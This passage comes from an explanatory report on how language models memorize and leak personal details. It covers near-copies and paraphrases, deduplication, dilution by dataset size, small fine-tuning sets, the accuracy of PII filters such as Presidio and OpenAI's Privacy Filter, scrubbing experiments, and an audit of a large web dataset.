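where ν is the number of exact copies that would produce the same level of memorization. Both sides subtract one because the original canary is always in the data. In one run, a canary with nine altered versions, each with ten tokens replaced, was memorized as well as 6.36 exact copies would have been. Each near-copy was therefore worth 5.36/9, or about 0.6 of an exact one.

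Across four models with about one to three billion weights, a near-copy with 10% of its tokens replaced counted as 0.60–0.65 of an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced counted as 0.13–0.19. Near-copies also made extraction easier. The largest GPT-Neo model in the study was given the first 75 tokens of a canary, and its continuation was compared with the true one. The average similarity was 0.47 after training on ten exact copies, 0.30 after one exact copy and nine with 10% of their tokens replaced, and about 0.19 after one copy alone.

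Deduplication could be much less effective if it misses near-copies. One exact copy and nine near-copies worth 0.6 each are equivalent to 6.4 exact copies. Under the cube rule, the model would reproduce the passage at 0.64^3, or about a quarter, of the rate for ten exact copies. If the software had removed all nine near-copies, it would do so at a thousandth of the ten-copy rate. This rough calculation mixes two different measures of memorization, so only the size of the gap between the two results is informative.

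Near-copies are common in real training data. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a dataset of 627 billion tokens whose makers had removed near-identical documents. The researchers picked 100 passages that each still occurred about 1,000 times and, extrapolating from 5% of the data, estimated that each had about 4,000 further near-copies within 14 edits. Removing exact 50-token repeats would still leave an average of 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits. These passages are not typical, since the researchers chose them for being repeated so often. One example is a series of Wikipedia articles about French communes that follow the same template.

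Templates also show why these numbers do not translate directly into risk for a person. In a set of directory entries, the frame stays the same while the name and number change, so the near-copies mainly reinforce the frame. Oduya's risk arises because her number stays the same while the words around it change. The study's closest test to this cut canaries into pieces and scattered them separately through the data. Pieces of 20 tokens still counted as 0.48 of an exact copy, and pieces of ten tokens as 0.31. This suggests that short strings can add to memorization without their surrounding text, though the study did not test phone numbers.

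### The same facts in different words

Some pages about a person share hardly any wording. Shilov and colleagues had three other language models paraphrase the canaries, and each paraphrase was worth only 0.13–0.34 of an exact copy. Paraphrases that kept more of the original wording were worth more. A near-copy with 15% of its tokens replaced at random, which garbles the meaning, was worth 0.43, more than any of the paraphrases. They conclude that models memorize mainly through shared tokens and that shared meaning plays a small part.

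That conclusion is about memorizing a particular passage, but people usually care more about whether a model learns the fact it contains. The models in the *Hubble* experiments also learned facts from paraphrased biographies. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion may also apply less to larger models. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared how a text and its translation would each change a model's weights. In weaker models, the two changes were often no more alike than those from unrelated texts. In more capable models they were clearly more alike, so a translation or rewording works increasingly like another copy. Kazdan and colleagues did not measure memorization of personal details, but their result suggests that as models improve, deduplication based on wording will miss more of the text that has the effect of a repeat.

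Text that uses different names for the same person can also add to what a model recalls about them. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models factual questions about people and things under several names each. The answers could change with the name used. Pythia-12B correctly said that David Guetta was a DJ but said that Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, was an actor. Where the researchers could search the training data, accuracy rose with the frequency of the name used in the question, and often also with the combined frequency of all the names for that person or thing. Pages about "M. Oduya" may therefore strengthen what a model can recall about Marta Oduya. This evidence is correlational and comes from subjects well known enough to have a Wikipedia article.

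### Tests on real contact details

Few researchers have tested deduplication directly on personal details, and they have used fairly small models. The most direct test, Maricato's *Leak It* (2026), uses the Pythia models, which come in pairs, one trained on the Pile and the other on a deduplicated version. Maricato chose 500 documents from the Pile, 300 with a real email address and 200 with a phone number. He gave the models the text just before each detail and sampled 32 continuations. A document counted as leaked if the model produced the exact detail after that text but not after unrelated text.

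Pythia-2.8B leaked the detail in 12.8% of the documents, and the version trained on deduplicated data leaked it in 14.0%. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. With a sample of this size, we can't rule out that deduplication reduces leaks modestly, but a tenfold reduction would have been visible, because the deduplicated model would have leaked about six times instead of 70.

Several factors could explain why the benefit seen for long passages does not appear here. The Pile was deduplicated coarsely, so short details could survive on pages that otherwise differed. Leaks were about three times as common in computer code as in prose, and programmers often put the same contact line at the top of many different files. Some of the leaks may be guesses, since Maricato's control excludes addresses that a model produces in any context but not those it works out from a name in the preceding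 text. Finally, EleutherAI, which built Pythia, trained both versions on the same number of tokens, so the deduplicated model went over its smaller dataset about one and a half times, which could offset some of the benefit.

Membership inference results are similar for the same family of models. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) reports that deduplication changed the accuracy of a standard test by at most about 0.01 in models of up to 6.9 billion weights. For comments from the forum Hacker News, accuracy was only 0.58 before deduplication, so there was little to reduce. For code from GitHub, accuracy in the largest model stayed at 0.82. *AttenMIA* (2026), which uses a different test based on the model's internal signals, also found only a marginal reduction. It suggests that finer deduplication may be necessary but could also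 remove useful knowledge.

Deduplication does not remove details that occur only once, and how often a model reproduces them depends heavily on its size. The models that Kandpal and colleagues studied, which had up to 1.5 billion weights, very rarely output such text unprompted, but larger models reproduce more at every level of duplication. Lee and colleagues say that deduplication is not enough for bank passwords and medical records, which they think should never be in training data.

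## Does training on more data raise or lower the risk to each person?

Under data minimization, developers train on less data. In several experiments, however, models memorized a detail less well when the rest of the training data was larger. A developer who halves the training set to protect people could therefore make the model more likely to reveal the details that remain. Whether that happens depends mostly on how many copies of those details are left.

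### The same copies in a larger dataset

The most direct evidence comes from *Hubble*, a set of open models trained partly on invented biographies. The researchers trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, each on 100 billion and on 500 billion tokens of filtered web text. For each of the four combinations, they trained one model on the web text alone and another on the same text plus inserted test material. They randomly assigned each biography to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so that biographies that were easy to memorize were no more likely to have many copies. They also removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the test material, because the overlap would have made these counts inaccurate. The inserted text was about 80 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller dataset and 0.016% of the larger one.

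For the same number of copies, the 8-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than the one trained on 100 billion in nearly every test. The experiment compared only two dataset sizes, so it shows the direction of this dilution effect but doesn't give a formula for it.

A larger model has the opposite effect. The scores below come from a simple membership inference method, applied to the biographies with the models trained on 500 billion tokens. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

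| Copies of the biography | 1 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Larger Pythia models also leaked more in tests. When Maricato gave models of different sizes the same 500 documents with real contact details, the share that leaked rose from 5.6% with 410 million weights to 16.6% with 6.9 billion. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) compared which passages each model could complete. The largest model, with 12 billion weights, had memorized 95.6% of what the smallest had, but those passages made up only 19.7% of everything it had memorized. A developer who finds that a small model leaks little therefore can't assume that a large one will too. Developers also tend to enlarge models and datasets together,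 so the larger model may cancel out some or all of the dilution from the added data.

### What the tester already knows

In the easiest *Hubble* test, the prompt contained the whole biography except for one detail, and the researchers checked which of ten candidate answers (15 for email addresses) the model assigned the highest probability. The 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens was right nearly 100% of the time with only 16 copies of the biography in its training data. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt contained only the person's name, and lower again when the model had to write the answer itself. A stranger who knows only Marta Oduya's name is therefore far less likely to succeed than the near-100% figure suggests, though a former colleague who knows her birthday, university and employer has a better chance.

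The result also depends on the kind of detail. The models could produce email addresses from every type of prompt. They could complete a long random ID code when given the rest of the biography, but from the name alone they wrote a generic sentence. When given just a name and nationality, they chose the right occupation less than half the time, while they identified most other details almost perfectly after training on many copies. Even models that had not trained on the biographies could sometimes guess nationality from the name.

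*Hubble* also includes models trained on biographies in which each exact copy was replaced with a different rewording. In the easiest test, this lowered the larger model's accuracy only from 100% to 89%. When the prompt contained only the name, the larger model did better with reworded biographies than with exact copies, provided there were many of them. The smaller model couldn't write out the details after training on reworded text, so this ability seems to depend on size. The differently worded mentions of Oduya's number that deduplication misses may therefore act as repeats of one fact when a large model trains on them.

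### When more data dilutes nothing

Suppose Oduya's number occurs 16 times in a scrape of 100 billion tokens, or 0.16 times per billion. If the developer adds 400 billion tokens that don't contain her number, it occurs 0.032 times per billion, a fifth as often. *Hubble* tested this situation by keeping the number of copies fixed.

A larger scrape of the same kinds of sites would probably also find more directories and concert listings. If it brings the total to 80 copies, her number still occurs 0.16 times per billion tokens, so the extra data hasn't diluted it. Adding old novels or computer-generated mathematics exercises would leave the count at 16, but adding more local web pages might raise it. Training on the original 100 billion tokens five times doesn't dilute her number either, because the model then trains on each of her 16 copies five times.

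Dilution can lower the risk to each person, but a larger scrape usually covers more people, so the number exposed can still rise. The expected number is the number of people in the dataset multiplied by the probability that the model can reveal each person's details. Suppose a dataset contains 1 million people's phone numbers and the model can reveal 1% of them, or 10,000. If the dataset grows to 5 million numbers and dilution lowers the rate to 0.4%, each of the original million people is safer, but the model can now reveal 20,000 numbers. The 4 million people added, whose numbers the model could not have recalled before, now face some risk.

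The figures in this example are invented, but totals do seem to grow in practice. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports that, despite deduplication, the total number of memorized sequences kept increasing even with a training set of 6 trillion tokens. A lower average risk would also not satisfy the EDPB's test for anonymity, because that test covers every person concerned.

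### Details from early in training

*Hubble* also tested whether the point in training at which a model encounters a detail affects how well it memorizes it. Six models, each with 1 billion weights, were trained on 100 billion tokens, with the test material inserted only during a particular half or quarter of training. The finished model had not memorized the material when all the copies came in the first quarter, but when they came in the last quarter, it memorized more than if they had been spread throughout. In versions saved during training, memorization rose while copies kept arriving, peaked after the last one, and then declined.

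*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) found the same kind of forgetting with test questions that had got into the training data. As training continued on more text, even 12 copies of a question could stop making a significant difference to a model's score. In a model with 124 million weights, much of the effect disappeared after another 2.5 billion tokens. The researchers also tested repeating the same 100 million tokens instead of adding new ones, and concluded that new text is important for forgetting. This is another reason repeated passes are a poor substitute for a larger dataset.

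An earlier study of the Pythia models, which Biderman and colleagues cite, found that a passage's position in training did not affect whether the model memorized it. The two results may be compatible, because in ordinary training data a passage that occurs early may also have later copies that refresh the model's memory of it. *Hubble* ruled this out by controlling where every copy appeared.

The *Hubble* researchers recommend placing sensitive data early in training. This is useful for a developer who needs such documents for some other reason. But a filter must first find every page with Oduya's number, and a developer who has found them could usually delete the number instead. A single missed page near the end of training would undo part of the benefit. Some details that a model doesn't reveal early in training also become extractable later.

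### How much a model can store

Dilution makes sense if a model has limited room for memorized text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured that room in bits. They count how much more probable a text is under the trained model than under a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of language. If p is the probability under the trained model and q the probability under the reference, the number of memorized bits is

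log₂(p / q),

or zero if p is smaller than q. A random ten-digit phone number has a probability of one in ten billion under the reference. If the trained model gives it a probability of 0.9, it has memorized about 33 bits.

To find the most a model can memorize, researchers trained small models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no general patterns to learn. As the datasets grew, the total amount memorized rose, then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight, based on invented facts. It also cites work in which the number of stored facts grew with both model size and repeated passes over the data.

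Morris and colleagues cite a recent model with 8 billion weights that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can store 28.8 billion bits, or less than 0.002 bits per training token. The *Hubble* model of about the same size had roughly 0.06 bits per token when trained on 500 billion tokens and 0.29 when trained on 100 billion. Commercial training therefore dilutes the data much more than *Hubble* tested, at least for models of this size.

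When models were trained on real text, they memorized less about each passage and relied more on general patterns once the dataset exceeded their capacity. With enough carefully deduplicated text, a model completed passages from its training data no more often than unseen ones. Morris and colleagues also predict that simple membership inference will fail on an average passage if a model has trained on at least 100 tokens per weight.

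That prediction doesn't cover repeated details. The smaller *Hubble* model had about 500 training tokens per weight, and its membership score was close to chance for biographies with one copy but 0.93 for those with 64 copies. A model also doesn't have to divide its capacity evenly across tokens. If the 8-billion-weight model stored nothing but random ten-digit numbers, its 28.8 billion bits of capacity would be enough for about 870 million of them. So a model could memorize Oduya's number completely even if its average capacity per token is tiny.

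Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, offer an explanation of which details get that capacity. They compare a well-trained model to a bag with limited space, which is best filled with whatever reduces the total loss most. Learning a common fact reduces the loss each time it appears, while learning a rare one may reduce the total less than a slight improvement at predicting ordinary web text would.

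In their experiments, this produced sudden jumps in recall. They trained models with 410 million weights on a mixture of web text and 1.28 million invented biographies. When the biographies made up 30% of the mixture or less, the models recalled almost none of the details, but at 40% they recalled about 80% of them. Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. A model with 70 million weights still recalled almost nothing after training on each of 320,000 biographies about 3,000 times, at a 20% share. In *Hubble*, only 16 copies were enough for a model over a hundred times as large, although the prompts in that test supplied most of the biography. No particular number of copies is safe or unsafe for every model.

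Gu and colleagues tried to make models learn more facts, in part by discarding a random subset of the biographies. The remaining biographies then appeared more often within the same share of training, and the models memorized more biographies overall. A developer who deletes half the people from a dataset and then repeats the other half to fill the gap therefore increases the privacy risk to everyone who remains.

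### Small fine-tuning sets

Fine-tuning data may consist of only a few hundred records, with much less other text to dilute them. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *TRAP*, using invented job applications, student essays with replacement personal details, and medical cases they had linked to invented patient codes. In the job application test, the models learned to pick out an applicant's contact details from a long file. The researchers then removed the file, leaving only the name and application number, so a model could answer correctly only from memory.

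Models trained on smaller sets memorized each record more strongly. In one series, the models learned to produce secret codes for between 20 and 2,198 applicants. After long training, being in the training data made a code about 5,500 times as probable with the smallest set and 2.7 times as probable with the largest. In three of the four series where the researchers checked, training did not go over the small sets more times before it stopped, so extra repetition does not explain the difference there. They think the main reason is that each record in a small set accounts for a larger share of the changes to the weights.

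Training longer also increased memorization. Developers often use early stopping, which ends training when the loss on a separate set of examples stops improving. At that point, training on a secret code had made it 2.6 times as probable on average, across 35 combinations of dataset size and difficulty. With further training, that average rose to about 112 times. Memorization usually kept growing until a model had made about ten times as many passes through the data as early stopping would have allowed, and then levelled off.

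More data can even raise the risk if it prolongs training. Fine-tuning a model with 160 million weights on 20 medical cases made the correct diagnosis about five times as probable when the prompt contained only the patient's code. Adding 2,000 job applications to the same 20 cases raised that to about 4,400 times. The model kept getting better at reading job applications, so the validation loss kept improving and training ran for 24 passes instead of four to eight, which gave the model more chances to memorize the patients. This was a single run, and the effect disappeared in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, which learned the main task within one or two passes. The result still shows that early stopping can fail to protect a few unusual records in a large, easier dataset.

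### Why model size matters less in one study

With early stopping, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent effect of model size, which seems to contradict *Hubble*. But their result depends heavily on how they trained each model. On the student essays, the largest model memorized most when all models had the same learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. But it memorized least when the researchers lowered its learning rate, as developers often do for larger models. On the medical cases, larger models generally memorized more, even with early stopping. After longer training, size increased memorization more broadly.

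*Hubble* trained its small and large models without early stopping, on the same number of tokens and with the same learning rate, so the researchers could isolate the effect of size. The fine-tuning study stopped each model at its own best point, which a larger model may reach sooner. It also mostly compared models with 70 million to 1 billion weights, while *Hubble*'s models start at 1 billion. Its results are therefore weak evidence that large models are safe, although they do show that careful fine-tuning can offset some of the effect of size.

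The two studies mostly agree on how the amount of data affects risk. In both, a detail was safer when it made up a smaller part of training. The 20 medical cases were the exception, because adding other records also increased the number of passes.

Extra data can protect people in another way. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues split a fine-tuning set into two halves and trained a reference model on one of them. While training the main model on the other half, they added a penalty for each token equal to

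w × max(0, log p − log r − ε),

where p and r are the probabilities that the main model and the reference give to the correct token, w sets the strength of the penalty, and ε is the gap they allow. Both models can learn a general pattern, so it causes little or no penalty. Only the main model trains on a given person's phone number, so memorizing that number opens a gap and the penalty pushes back. The method doesn't need a filter to identify the number as personal.

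In a test with 20 random secrets among 2,000 records, an ordinary model memorized the secrets almost perfectly. With the penalty, leakage fell nearly to the level of an untrained model, while the loss rose by only a few thousandths. Training an ordinary model on both halves of the data also reduced memorization, but it gave a worse balance between privacy and performance than the penalty did. In these tests, using the second half to train a reference model protected people better than using it as extra training text. The reference model itself has no such protection, so a developer would need to keep it private. The method also offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy.

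### Fewer copies or less text

Models reveal real contact details far more often when those details are repeated in the training data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) counted how often Enron email addresses occurred in the training data and how often a model produced them. Across 63 runs, the models revealed 3 of 1,806 addresses that occurred once, or about 1 in 600, and 1,191 of 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times, or about 1 in 4. Addresses that occurred at least 14 times made up a fifth of all the addresses but 83% of those revealed. For phone numbers, the rate rose from 1.4% to 26.3%.

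The rate for email addresses barely changed up to 13 occurrences and then rose steeply, whereas Kandpal and colleagues found a 1,000-fold increase between one and ten copies of longer passages. The point at which repetition becomes dangerous therefore varies with the model and the test. The Enron comparison also can't separate the effect of repetition from other differences between the addresses. For example, frequently used addresses may be easier to guess. But rates also rose with repetition in the experiments that controlled the number of copies.

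For Oduya, removing 15 of the 16 copies of her number from 100 billion tokens would make it 16 times rarer. Diluting it to the same degree would require expanding the dataset to 1.6 trillion tokens without adding another copy. Deleting copies also avoids collecting other people's details, and deleting the last one would leave the model no copy to learn from. Removing chemistry textbooks from the same dataset would make her number a larger share of what was left. Reducing the data therefore protects her when it removes copies of her personal details, but not merely by making the dataset smaller.

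Fine-tuning makes this harder because the useful records are often the personal ones. A clinic that adds 2,000 patient letters to a set of 200 will probably reduce the risk to each of the first 200 patients, but it also gives the model 2,000 more people's details to memorize. Filtering names and contact details out of the original letters would protect those patients without adding anyone else's data, as long as the filter finds those details.

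## How well do filters find and remove personal details?

The best current filters find nearly all personal details in some tests, but far fewer when the text is unfamiliar or the test uses a different definition of personal details. Even a filter that caught every identifier would leave facts that can identify a person.

### Patterns, name taggers and trained filters

The simplest filters search for patterns. An email address is a run of letters, digits and a few permitted symbols, followed by an @ sign, a domain name, a dot and an ending such as "com". A developer writes this pattern as a rule, and software checks the whole corpus against it. Similar rules find phone numbers, card numbers and other details with a fixed format. These rules run quickly and take little computing power, but they check only the format. A rule for ten-digit phone numbers will also delete ten-digit part numbers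 and miss phone numbers spelled out in words.

Names have no fixed format, so developers find them with name taggers, which are models trained on text in which annotators have marked the names of people, places and organizations. A tagger uses the surrounding words to estimate how likely each token is to be part of a name. Presidio, a widely used tool from Microsoft, combines patterns with a name tagger and covers 18 types of detail, according to *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026). Presidio works best on details with a standard format and often fails on those that only the context reveals, such as a username in a log file.

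OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which anyone can download, is a newer kind of filter trained specifically on personal details. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) lists its eight labels: names, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Most of the labels apply only to private people, so the filter should leave a company's switchboard number alone.

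OpenAI first trained the model to predict the next token. It then replaced the output layer with one that gives probabilities for labels, and let the model use the text after each token as well as the text before it. It trained this version on public and synthetic text with the personal details marked. Where public text was unmarked, a model from the GPT-5 family added the labels, so the filter's standard for what is personal comes partly from that model.

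For each token, the finished filter gives 33 probabilities. One is the probability that the token is not personal. The other 32 are split evenly among the eight labels, and each label's four are the probabilities that the token begins a detail, continues it, ends it or is the whole detail. In "Ring Marta Oduya", the filter should mark "Marta" as the beginning of a name and "Oduya" as the end. A final step chooses the most probable sequence of marks, excluding impossible ones, such as a name that continues before it begins. Users can adjust this step to make the filter flag more or less text.

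### Why one filter scores both 0.96 and 0.33

A filter can fail by missing personal details or by flagging ordinary text. The detection rate R measures the first problem. Precision, P, measures the second, as the share of flagged text that really is personal. The usual summary score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 is high only if a filter's detection rate and precision are both high. If 1% of a text is personal, a filter that flags everything has a detection rate of 100% but a precision of 1%, so its F1 is only 0.02.

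In a synthetic test in six European languages, the Privacy Filter found 98.0% of the personal tokens with a precision of 94.0%, for an F1 of 0.96. On synthetic legal and medical questions, its F1 was 0.55. That test counts only details about the person asking, so the filter lost precision whenever it flagged someone else's name. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the test's training examples raised its F1 to 0.96.

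A harder comparison uses PIIBench, which Jha assembled from ten existing datasets. *Surprise Masking* (Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, October 2026) reports these results, counted in individual characters, for PIIBench's 100,002 test records.

| Filter | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Filter as shipped | 78.4% | 20.5% | 0.325 |
| Privacy Filter with a tuned threshold | 43.5% | 62.5% | 0.513 |
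| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 78.2% | 78.7% | 0.785 |

For the second row, they used separate PIIBench records to choose how confident the filter must be before it flags a token. DeBERTa is an open language model from Microsoft. Jha (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Over Architectural Complexity*, had fine-tuned it on about 800,000 PIIBench training records, which took 12 hours on one graphics chip. The table's DeBERTa filter is presumably this model or a similar one, so it would have learned what PIIBench counts as personal.

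PIIBench's 82 labels cover many details that few people would call personal, such as revenue figures from company filings. Financial items, places, and employers and other organizations make up about half of the labelled characters, and the Privacy Filter has no label for many of these. The 20.5% therefore doesn't mean that the filter misses four out of five phone numbers.

Jha's fine-tuned filter had an F1 of 0.995 for one phone number label and 0.86 for another, but only 0.55 for one of the name labels. There are two phone labels because the source datasets used different terms. Jha counted a detail as correct only if the filter gave its exact boundaries and exact label, so some of these errors would not matter to a developer who only wants the detail removed. Under this scoring, Jha's filter had an overall F1 of 0.65, compared with 0.14 for Presidio.

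### False alarms in a web-scale corpus

Personal details make up about 16% of the characters in PIIBench, under the benchmark's broad definition. They are probably much rarer on the web, so false alarms are a bigger problem there. The published figures imply that Privacy Filter as released wrongly flagged about 1% of the characters that weren't personal details, the fine-tuned DeBERTa 4% and the tuned Privacy Filter 15%.

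Suppose that 1% of the characters in a web corpus are personal and that these rates stay the same. In every million characters, the tuned Privacy Filter would remove 6,250 of the 10,000 personal ones and about 151,000 of the 990,000 others, so only 4% of what it removed would be personal. The fine-tuned DeBERTa would remove 7,870 personal characters and about 41,000 others, so 16% of what it removed would be personal.

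The real rates could well be lower, because some apparent false alarms are personal details that nobody had labelled. De Bourcy and colleagues found about 10,000 of these in the six-language test. Still, the example shows why a developer can't simply lower the threshold until the filter catches everything. F1 also weights misses and false alarms equally, but a developer may rather lose some ordinary text than leave one medical record number in the corpus.

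### How many copies survive

Suppose Oduya's phone number occurs 20 times and the filter detects 95% of copies. On average, 20 × 0.05 = 1 copy survives. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance that the filter catches all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance that at least one copy remains.

When a filter misses one copy of a personal detail, it is often more likely to miss the others, because the copies may share whatever caused the miss. In de Bourcy and colleagues' English tests, the Privacy Filter detected 92% of phone numbers when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came just before them, 57% when the phrase came afterwards, and 32% when there was no such phrase. If 20 directories print Oduya's number in a table with no such phrase, the filter may miss it in every one.

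The format and language of a page also affect how many details the filter finds. It found 67% of details when the digits were written as words and 63% when the spacing was unusual. In synthetic tests, its detection rate ranged from 93% for Portuguese to 80% for Hausa. It is also more likely to miss names that are uncommon or follow conventions that were rare in its training data. A filter that finds 95% of details on average can therefore find nearly all of some people's details but repeatedly miss those of others.

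In the extreme case, the filter catches either all 20 copies of a number or none. An average of one copy still survives, but the chance that any survive falls from 64% with independent misses to 5%, and in those cases all 20 remain. If leakage rises in proportion to the copy count, the expected leakage is the same as with independent misses. If it rises with the cube of the copy count, as Kandpal and colleagues found for longer passages, the expected leakage is about 85 times higher, because the average cubed count is 400 (0.05 × 20³) instead of about 4.7.

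Developers can reduce this problem by searching the rest of the corpus for any number that the filter has found once. Tyagi and colleagues do something similar in their masking method. If misses are independent, a number would then survive only when the filter missed all 20 copies, which is extremely unlikely. The search doesn't help with numbers that the filter never finds, and it works badly for names because many people share them.

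### Drop the page, delete the detail or invent another

When a filter finds a personal detail, the developer can drop the whole page, which also removes any details the filter missed. For example, if the filter detects a treasurer's email address but not her phone number, dropping the page removes both.

If the developer replaces only the detail with a placeholder, the choice of placeholder affects privacy. A single generic placeholder for everything reveals least. One that gives the type of detail, such as "name" or "place", helps the model learn how sentences work. Using the same made-up code every time a particular name occurs lets the model follow one person through a long document, but it also makes facts about that person easier to link. For example, if one code stands for both a choir's treasurer and the person who complained about a tram line, someone who recognizes the treasurer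 also learns who made the complaint.

In Joshi and Smith's Enron experiment, replacing personal details with fictional ones raised perplexity less than deleting them. Replacement may also help hide details the filter missed. If 19 copies of Oduya's number become 19 different invented numbers and one real copy survives, someone who extracts a number can't easily tell whether it is hers. If all 19 become the same invented number, the model is much more likely to output that one, which would give false information about her.

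### What scrubbing did to trained models

Detection rates don't directly show how much less a model will leak. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 models on scrubbed and unscrubbed versions of European Court of Human Rights cases, Enron emails and online reviews of healthcare providers. The scrubber combined Presidio with a second name tagger to look for 21 types of personal detail, and replaced each detail it found with a generic placeholder.

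The fullest comparison used the court cases, a model with 774 million weights and three tests. In the first test, the researchers generated 15,000 texts without a prompt and searched them for personal details from the training data, excluding any that the public GPT-2 model also produced. In the second, they blanked out a name in a training sentence and used the model to help fill it in. The third was the same, but with 100 candidates to choose from, one of them correct.

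| Test | Without scrubbing | With scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training details found in free output | 23% | 0% |
| Blanked names correctly filled in | 18% | 0% |
| Correct choice among 100 candidates | 70% | 1% |

A 1% result in the last test is no better than chance. Membership inference remained fairly effective, scoring 0.82 compared with 0.96 before, probably because the model retained the rest of each sentence.

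Scrubbing also made the model worse at predicting unseen court text, raising perplexity from 9 to 16. Perplexity was 14 when the researchers trained on unscrubbed data and masked the details in the model's output instead, so much of the increase comes from the missing details themselves.

The zeros overstate how well scrubbing works, because Lukas and colleagues used the same taggers to scrub the training data and to count the leaks. If the taggers missed a name while scrubbing, it would stay in the training data, and they would probably miss it again when counting leaks. The researchers acknowledge this limit and cite earlier work in which a tagger fine-tuned on hand-labelled court cases found 84–93% of the personal details, compared with 77% for one without that training.

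Lukas and colleagues found that models produced a detail about twice as often when it occurred twice as often in the training data. Roughly, then, if their scrubber had found only 77% of the mentions, at random, the remaining 23% would lead the model to produce real details about a quarter as often as before, which is a useful reduction but far from zero. Later comparisons are less favourable, and in the code experiments by Tyagi and colleagues, masking what the Privacy Filter flagged did little to prevent extraction.

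### Facts that identify someone without a name

A filter could remove Oduya's name and number but leave a sentence saying that the choir's treasurer is a retired harbour pilot with a rare blood disease, and anyone in the village would know who that is. Lukas and colleagues cite research showing that gender, date of birth and postal code together single out 63–87% of people in the United States. They also note that no publicly available tagger flagged more complex clues, such as a description of someone's appearance.

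The Privacy Filter has no label for a diagnosis or an occupation. Its developers chose to focus on identifiers and often to keep context that is not strongly linked to a person. Removing every diagnosis and occupation would be a poor solution, because a model needs text about diseases and jobs to learn about them. Whether a diagnosis identifies someone depends on what else is on the page and what the reader already knows.

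Tyagi and colleagues tested the filter on 200 biographical transcripts from RAT-Bench, a test in which an automated attacker tries to work out who a text is about. After the shipped Privacy Filter processed the transcripts, the attacker still identified 52% of the people. A more aggressive setting lowered this to 45%. When GPT-5.5, an OpenAI language model, rewrote the whole transcripts to remove identifying information, the rate fell to 5–7%. These transcripts are full of personal facts, so the rate for ordinary web pages would be different. The 52% includes people whose identifiers the filter missed.

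Tyagi and colleagues estimate that rewriting everything costs $25–31 per million tokens, compared with $0.16 for the Privacy Filter. For a trillion-token corpus, that would be $25–31 million instead of $160,000. Rewriting can also remove too much. On a second benchmark, where a written policy specified which facts a document must not disclose, the most thorough GPT-5.5 rewrite removed 93% of the prohibited facts but kept only half of the permitted ones.

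### What remains in a real corpus

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) is the best source for a detailed audit of a large training set. It examines DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned web images that developers use to train image models. The collection's curators had removed duplicates and sexual or toxic material, and had set the download software to blur any face that a detection program found. Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of the collection, used keywords and Presidio to pick out suspicious items, and checked those by hand.

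The sample contained credit cards, passports, driving licences, Social Security numbers and children's birth certificates. It also contained 805 real-looking résumés, 168 of which matched people with an online presence, such as a LinkedIn profile. Those 168 matches are only about one in 76,000 items, but that rate implies between 136,000 and 200,000 such résumés in the full collection. Some résumés in the sample listed disabilities, criminal records or the birth dates of the applicant's children. At least 20 appeared on more than one image-hosting site, so someone who deleted the original could still be in the collection.

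The face detector also missed many people. Hong and colleagues ran a second detector on 100,000 images and checked the 1,445 where only the second detector found a face. Of these, 854 showed real people. The researchers estimate that at least 100 million images in the full collection contain a face that the software does not blur, although most of these faces are small. Presidio often made the opposite error, flagging random strings of digits as identity or account numbers, so the researchers did not rely on its raw counts.

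The audit shows how much personal information can get past a cleaning process aimed mainly at faces, but not how much a good text filter would have missed. The totals are minimums because Hong and colleagues could count only what their searches found.

### What developers say they do

Leading developers now describe some of this work, but only in general terms. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a source and says the company uses "advanced data filtering processes to reduce personal information" in its training data. The June 2026 system card for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* mentions several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification. That description does not specify what the classifiers remove.

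Neither statement gives a detection rate or compares leakage with and without the filtering. OpenAI has published much more about the Privacy Filter, and its model card recommends the filter for preparing training data, among other uses. But the card's tests measure how well the filter finds personal details, not whether a model trained on the filtered text reveals less. To find out, a developer would have to check a sample of the filtered corpus by hand and train comparable models with and without the filter, as Lukas and colleagues did on a small scale. They would also have to count the leaks with a different detector from the one used for filtering.

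## Can removing one person's details expose another's?

Removing some people's details from the training data, through a filter or a deletion request, can change the risk to people whose details remain, because how readily a model reveals a detail depends partly on what else it trained on. In small experiments with language models, removing some email addresses caused the models to reveal a few others. The evidence is stronger for image classifiers, where removing the most exposed examples helped much less than expected.

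### Addresses that come out later

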